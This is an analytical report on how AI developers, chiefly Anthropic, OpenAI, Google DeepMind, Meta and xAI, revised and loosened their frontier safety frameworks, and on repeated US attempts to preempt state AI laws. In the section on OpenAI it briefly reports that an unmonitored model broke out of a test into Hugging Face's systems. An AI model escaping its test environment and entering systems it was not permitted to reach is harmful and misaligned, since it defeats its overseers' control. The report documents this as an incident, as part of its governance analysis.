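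### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little danger, but passing did not show that they posed a serious danger either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

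The same problem arose with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic expected models over the higher thresholds to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

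Some of those safeguards might also have been impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

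Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became this capable, governments would see the danger and act. It said that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that without rules for everyone, a developer that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

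In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it would be unable to abandon its commitments later.

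### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics' case rests on the plain meaning of the old text. A company that commits not to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards seems to be promising to stop if it doesn't have them. Warning readers that the promise may change is not the same as telling them to discount it, and the warning Karnofsky cites was about other developers failing to keep similar commitments. When Anthropic dropped the promise, it still described having to pause alone as a future situation. The promise was also most valuable when it was hard to keep, so a company that drops it as that difficulty approaches has removed most of its value.

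Rewriting the policy early did have an advantage, because it gave employees, customers and governments time to respond before the rule was needed. If Anthropic had waited until it had a finished model it could not release under the old rules, it would have faced the same complaint as in May 2025, with far more money at stake.

Karnofsky says Anthropic could always revise the policy, and a commenter on his post complained about the same thing. If they are right, the old commitment was weaker than it sounded, so Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than the critics suggest. It would also mean that for more than two years the company had received credit for a stronger promise than it had made. Anthropic's own explanation largely supports Hermle and Leicht's 2024 prediction that commercial pressure would undo such policies, though the company adds that the rules were also badly designed.

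Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for the research centre GovAI, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They value the roadmap and Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but note that both still rely largely on the company's account of itself. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They conclude that whether the change is good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

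The early evidence on the first of these conditions is fairly good. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the security research projects on its roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing its results with those of outside participants in a bug bounty programme. Anthropic chose both goals and judged for itself whether it had met them.

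METR has provided a more independent check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Outside review can therefore produce public disagreement with the company. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and share its broad conclusions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

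### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The table groups the main changes by whether they require more or less of the company. The grouping is partly a matter of judgment, and Anthropic describes several of the changes as clarifications.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | AI counts as doubling progress only if overall progress doubles, not just researchers' productivity | Looser than the alternative reading |
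| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Neither |
| 3.2 (April 29) | The trust may request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Tighter |
| 3.3 (May 26) | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 8) | The research threshold is not met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing | Looser |
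| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
| 3.4 | A Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose, in general terms, when it redacts a Risk Report | Tighter |

The change to the weapons threshold shows why it is hard to count how many times the policy was loosened. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Under the later wording, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a harder condition to meet, but the weapon only needs to be comparable to COVID-19, which is an easier one. The order in which a model would cross the two thresholds therefore depends on its abilities.

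The changes to the research threshold have a clearer direction, since Anthropic twice settled on a reading that would take longer to trigger. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and that AI keeps it at the usual rate. Researchers are then getting twice as much done as they would without AI, but under version 3.4 the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This distinction is coherent, but the company was redefining its most important threshold while its models were approaching it.

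Despite the redefinitions, Anthropic soon announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", in a November 2026 filing to investors quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The policy's extra duties apply to highly capable models, so it is unclear which duties the announcement triggered.

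### Refusals, restorations and the delay of November 2026

All eight amendments that Anthropic has published passed, because its changelog lists only what the board approved. Outsiders would not know if the directors had rejected a looser draft in 2024 or sent version 3.0 back three times. They also do not know how the directors voted or what the trust advised. They therefore cannot estimate a proposal's chance of success or tell whether that chance rises after a refusal.

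The best evidence of persistence is that Karnofsky pushed for the rewrite for a year, but drafting a new policy and persuading colleagues could easily take that long even if nobody refused. As far as is known, a single decision-maker, Anthropic, changed its mind about the pause once, after its competitors had kept pace and regulation had stalled.

Anthropic revised its definition of dangerous research automation in versions 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, and changed which attackers ASL-3 security must stop in both 2.0 and 2.2. As far as anyone can tell, each of these proposals succeeded, so the later ones were not retries of rejected proposals. The changes look more like gradual erosion, which the simple agenda-setter model produces only if the approver's views keep changing. The views of Anthropic's board could easily have changed, since the company was learning more about its models and facing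 more competition each year.

No revision has restored the unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic is free to pause, but Anthropic already had that freedom. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current.

Anthropic has nonetheless begun to slow down without being required to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the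 decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

The delay shows that a company can become more cautious in practice while its written rules stay loose. It binds Anthropic less than the old commitment did, because Anthropic can end it at any time and has not said what would oblige it to delay again. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, hopes to formalise these steps over time. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation to set the pace for the whole industry. He also says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have the clear lead that would trigger its remaining duty to delay on its own.

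These statements suggest that Anthropic has not restored the pause commitment because of competition and its leaders' own judgment. The leaders appear not to want a rule that binds only their own company. The amendment procedure does not appear to be the obstacle, since the leaders could propose restoring the commitment and the board could approve it at its next meeting, with no outside party able to object.

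## How twelve AI developers revised their safety frameworks

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other developer, so its record may not be typical. To see what developers generally do, Zhu gathered the public versions of the frameworks twelve developers published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Five of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) have never issued a second version. When the other seven changed a commitment, they usually loosened it. But they also added many new commitments, and if those count as tightening, loosening makes up only about half of the changes.

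### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu analyzed individual commitments, meaning any statements that the developer will, or may, follow some practice. For each pair of successive versions, Zhu checked whether each earlier commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments.

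A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" therefore counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

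The table gives the results for the twelve pairs of versions Zhu traced. "Loosened" includes commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Loosened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 17 (74%) | 8 |
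| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 27 | 17 (63%) | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 |
| All | 306 | 230 (75%) | 173 |

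### Testing the 75% figure

Zhu's headline figure of 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments. Including them gives a share that Zhu does not report but that follows from the published counts:

230 / (306 + 173) ≈ 48%

This share depends heavily on two companies. It rises to 55% without Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision, and falls to 40% without Anthropic, which made 103 of the 230 loosenings. The overall share may be slightly too low, because Naver's 2024 framework is public only as an English summary, so some of the commitments counted as new may be old ones.

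The 48% figure better shows whether tightening offsets loosening, which is the fourth premise of the repetition argument. The 75% figure matters more to someone relying on a particular promise. By Zhu's counts, a given revision loosened about 43% of existing commitments, strengthened 14%, and left 43% materially the same.

Each change counts equally in both percentages, so neither measures whether a framework became safer overall. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Meta used to say that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now says that it may do so if its safeguards bring the risk down far enough. Each of these counts as one loosening, but Meta's could easily matter more than its 57 additions combined.

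A revision can also improve a framework while weakening most of the commitments it changes. OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 commitments it changed in April 2025. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the new framework had a more sensible structure and handled misaligned models inside the company much better. He also thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't indicate how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

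A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely on whether commitments had become weaker or stronger. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and classed 77% and 78% of the changes as loosenings, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. But nobody except Zhu coded the documents by hand, and every model used Zhu's rules, so their agreement cannot show that the rules are right. The headline figure also depends heavily on the rule for mixed changes. If all 54 counted as strengthenings, the figure would fall from 75% to about 58%.

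Zhu excluded seven of the nineteen pairs of successive versions from these totals, and six of the seven were Anthropic's. As a check, Zhu traced one of those six, version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakenings and one addition.

The totals also exclude changes that developers made without issuing a new version. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

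Zhu's data do not include proposals that companies rejected, or show how often a later version restored a commitment that an earlier one had weakened. They can therefore show whether loosening outweighs tightening, but not whether the loosening took repeated attempts.

### What developers left out of their own accounts

Most developers publish a changelog or announcement with a new version of their framework, and Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each change. Under a strict standard, the account had to reveal that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The accounts failed this standard for 64% of the 392 material changes, including additions. A lenient standard required only a mention of the commitment or the group it belonged to, and the accounts failed it for 30%.

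OpenAI promised in its beta framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The 2025 version leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead highlighted "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks.

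One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to be the point where AI substantially sped up AI development, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company removed the multiple and the dates, leaving only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". In the announcement, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds, and they called the new version of the framework its "most comprehensive approach yet".

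xAI has never published an account of its revisions. Until June 2026, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It then replaced this limit with a general process for judging whether risks are acceptable. The old limit was hardly demanding, since a model could have lied 49% of the time and passed, but an outsider could at least check it.

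Once a company replaces a number in a threshold with a word like "substantially", it can also become more lenient without revising the text again. If "substantially faster" meant twice as fast last year and means three times as fast this year, comparing last year's text with this year's will show no change.

Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but describe them more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added.

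### Revisions that tightened

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It adds lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also recommends stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an overall improvement, but finds the new section on governance thin and notes that the company still relies largely on its own judgment. Even here, Google DeepMind clearly identified eight of the ten strengthenings in its changelog but none of the six weakenings.

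OpenAI may also be about to tighten its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after an unreleased model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had.

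OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Partly because of that accident, the company now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing cost. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company isolates and monitors its models but did not commit the company to keep doing so, which means OpenAI could easily drop the monitoring.

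### Outside assessments

The nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's immaturity does not fully explain the low scores.

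Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can later accept more risk without changing the text, whereas raising a stated maximum would be easy to see. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

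The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The seven reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

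The panel included several prominent researchers who are worried about advanced AI, and another panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses is easier to check than the grades, and the texts of Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks broadly support it. A company can weaken its most consequential promise and still rank higher overall, as Meta did when it rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index.

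### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let companies lower their safeguards without revising the framework itself. In October 2025 GovAI found that at least six of thirteen organisations with frameworks measured their models' risks partly against those of competitors' models. The reasoning is that relaxing a safeguard adds little danger if a comparable model already lacks it.

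These clauses have become broader. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed one if a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

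OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's current wording is less demanding. The company can treat the security of a model's weights as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.

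Suppose two companies with a clause like OpenAI's are at 20 and 30 on the laxity scale, and a third releases an equally capable model at 70. If the other conditions hold, both can move to just under 70. They cannot go further by citing each other, because each must stay stricter than the rival it cites. But if the third company later moves to 90, they can follow, so the least careful developer can set the standard for the others.

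GovAI doubts that companies can reliably compare the risks of their own models with those of competitors' models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without being sure whether it had crossed a threshold, and a competitor's model is harder to assess. A second dangerous model may also add substantial risk. Someone planning an attack may not know about the first model, or may get more help from using both. If each model had a 1% chance of escaping human control, having two could roughly double the risk. Harmful medical advice also becomes more common as more people use unsafe models.

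There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A safeguard that loses a company customers without making the world safer is hard to defend, and a company under enough pressure would probably abandon it anyway. Stating the conditions in advance is more honest, and OpenAI's duty to announce any change would make it visible. Without that duty, comparisons like Zhu's could miss a company loosening its safeguards. Zhu counts the adoption of OpenAI's clause as one weakening, but would not detect its later use because the text would stay the same.

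### Whether disclosure would make loosening costlier

California gives developers thirty days to publish and justify a material change. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have five business days to send a framework update to the AI Office. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and explain in a changelog how and why each update changed them.

Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. The accounts failed the strict standard for 60% of changes in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026, and for 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign that it helped.

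Zhu would require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Zhu would also accept a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for its largest, so the work is evidently manageable. But readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. A list that labels each change would be more useful, although the company would be judging its own changes.

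The duty also has to apply to the right document. OpenAI's official framework under California's law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those voluntary practices are the easiest to abandon, and OpenAI may be able to weaken them without justifying the change under California's law. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance document from the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

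Better disclosure would probably discourage small changes that companies expect nobody to notice. It is less likely to stop large ones, because companies have already made several of those openly. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause. OpenAI listed its competitor clause in its changelog, and Meta wrote in its own that its response to high risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Public criticism did not lead any of them to restore the old rule. A company that expects criticism for every retreat may also promise less in the first place.

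Visibility does little to deter a developer from weakening a commitment unless someone can act on it, such as a regulator that can object, a customer that can leave, or employees the company can't easily replace. Disclosure could help more with restoring a rule than with preventing its loss, because people who want an old commitment back have to know it existed, and a public list of changes would give them the wording to ask for.

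## Repeated attempts to override US state AI laws, and to pass them

Outsiders can see which proposals Congress has rejected, but they rarely learn which ones a company's board has. Between May 2025 and November 2026, federal politicians and agencies made ten proposals to override some or all state AI laws, and none has become a statute. Over much the same period, three states passed laws on the most capable models, after California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. So far, the side that wanted tighter rules has gained more from persistence, which counts against the fourth premise of the repetition argument. But a single act of Congress could still override all three states' laws.

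### What preemption does to a rule

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state laws, and Congress can also list subjects that states may not regulate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of preemption argue that a tangle of state rules would hold back AI innovation. Opponents think experimenting with policy is worth more than uniformity when a technology changes this fast.

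How much preemption loosens the rules depends on what, if anything, Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose California's rule is at 20 on the laxity scale, where 100 means no rule, and most other states have no rule. A moratorium that blocks state laws without a federal replacement puts every state at 100. If Congress adopts a federal rule at 40 and bars states from adding to it, every state goes to 40. Under floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, California stays at 20 and the states without a rule go to 40.

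Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so the strictest large state tends to set the practice everywhere. If a federal rule at 40 overrode state laws, a developer that used to meet California's 20 would have to meet only 40, even though 40 is stricter than most states' own rules.

### Ten proposals in eighteen months

| Proposal | Proposer | Veto players | Main concession | Outcome |
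|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | House Republicans | Majority of each chamber, president | Laws not specific to AI survive | House passed it, Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Five-year moratorium, June 2025 | Senators Cruz and Blackburn | Majority of each chamber, president | Half the length, with exemptions such as child safety | Blackburn withdrew a day later |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | House leaders, with President Trump's support | House, 60 senators, president | No serious federal standard | Leaders gave up in December |
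| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Trump | None for signing, courts for voiding a law | White House said it would spare laws protecting children and consumers | In force, but cancels no state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | White House | House, 60 senators, president | Federal protections for children | No statute |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | House, 60 senators, president | Federal duties for developers, three-year limit | Sponsors rewrote it |
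| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Courts | None | Still a proposal in late November |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | House, 60 senators, president | Preemption in three areas only, federal power to halt models | Not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | House, 60 senators, president | Duty of care, power to block releases | No public text by mid-September |
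| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Trahan | House, 60 senators, president | Stricter state laws survive | Trahan is updating the bill |

The first proposal had the easiest route because House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The House passed the bill by one vote. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could lose three of their own votes and still pass it with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

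Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans who doubted the moratorium, which threatened her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, agreed with her on a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws and laws on the use of a person's likeness, provided they placed no undue burden on AI. Blackburn then decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew from the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted to remove the whole provision.

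The 99–1 margin exaggerates how many senators would refuse every version. Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed. The few Republicans whose objections sank the deal are a better guide to the next vote than the final count.

That autumn, supporters turned to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, so it can carry provisions that lack the votes to pass alone. This route was easier to block than the first because it needed 60 votes in the Senate. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged at the time that the attempt was unlikely to succeed. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption.

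### Orders, threats and agency statements

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, days after the defence-bill attempt failed. Work on the order had begun before that failure, since Transformer published a draft on November 19. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

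A president can sign an executive order without anyone's consent, but the order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, so judges replace senators as veto players. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, faces the same obstacle. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, a court would still have to find a conflict.

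Pressure on state politicians worked better than these legal instruments. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, and its speaker cited Trump's view that the federal government should be in charge. The Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge ruled.

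*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite pressure from the White House, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, won 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator. The result may have had little to do with AI, but defying the White House evidently did not prevent him from winning.

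An order is also much easier to undo than a statute, because the next president can revoke it without Congress. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, compares the order to a cheque that its supporters then had to cash. The White House sought a statute in March 2026, when it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" along with laws on child protection, intellectual property and free speech.

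### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The first detailed bill came from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), both made concessions in their draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte accepted real federal duties, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. Trahan accepted a three-year ban on states enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

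Trahan's office said that a bipartisan draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. If a developer could comply only by changing how it trains a model, the law would probably be preempted. Under that test, the draft would have voided a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state rules on chatbots for children.

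The draft therefore threatened people who cared little about catastrophic risk. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought most AI safety groups would drop their opposition if the sponsors overrode only the state laws that the federal rules replaced.

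Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors came close to doing that. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would override state rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited the improvement to comments from researchers, experts and civil society groups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

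The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes several duties and powers that go beyond current state law. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside assessor access to their unredacted records at any time. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need new findings to renew a final order.

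However, the FRONTIER Act seems to drop the time limit on preemption. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the Act's summary mentions no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that nothing in the bill makes preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, the ban on state requirements could remain in force permanently.

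In September senators were discussing still larger concessions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had yet to settle how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to the headline of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

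### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which will let them decide which bills come to a vote. On November 19 Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act preempt only weaker state laws. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she adds that her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government order a developer to fix or pause a model. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January, she will have to reintroduce it.

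The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put the likely Democratic totals at 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Democrats would then need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass early in 2027. But Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps his veto. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override it.

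Democrats can now block any bill they think overrides state laws too broadly, and Trump can block any bill he thinks is too strict. If they can't agree, existing state laws stay in force and states can add to them. That outcome suits opponents of preemption much better than its supporters.

### Whether refusals forced the concessions

After the defence-bill defeat, Transformer predicted that the industry and its allies would have to concede far more the next time, and they did. The proposals went from ten years of preemption with no federal standard, to five years with exemptions, to three years with federal duties, to preemption in three areas, and finally to a federal minimum that states could exceed. This looks like the declining sequence of offers in the agenda-setting models.

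Cruz's record fits the models best, because he took part in both the early proposals and the later ones. In 2025 he sought a moratorium while offering almost nothing in return, and by September 2026 he was negotiating over a duty of care. But the concessions did not grow steadily from one attempt to the next. The defence-bill attempt conceded no more than the five-year deal had, even though the Senate had rejected the moratorium in between. The executive order conceded little, and the FRONTIER Act was narrower in scope but apparently longer-lasting.

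Preemption might have required larger concessions in 2026 even if Congress had never voted on it, because views of AI risk were also changing. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock reports that administration officials who had dismissed such risks then began to discuss licensing frontier models before release, and that Trahan said Mythos was her reason for backing a federal bill. Trahan's floor is also hardly a concession by a defeated proposer, since her party had just won.

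Delay also hurt the supporters of preemption more than its opponents. While Congress refused preemption, states went on passing laws, so supporters had more laws to override and more people to placate with each attempt. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that the five months lost since the summer had hurt the industry. In Oregon's school-budget votes, by contrast, voters came under more pressure each time they refused.

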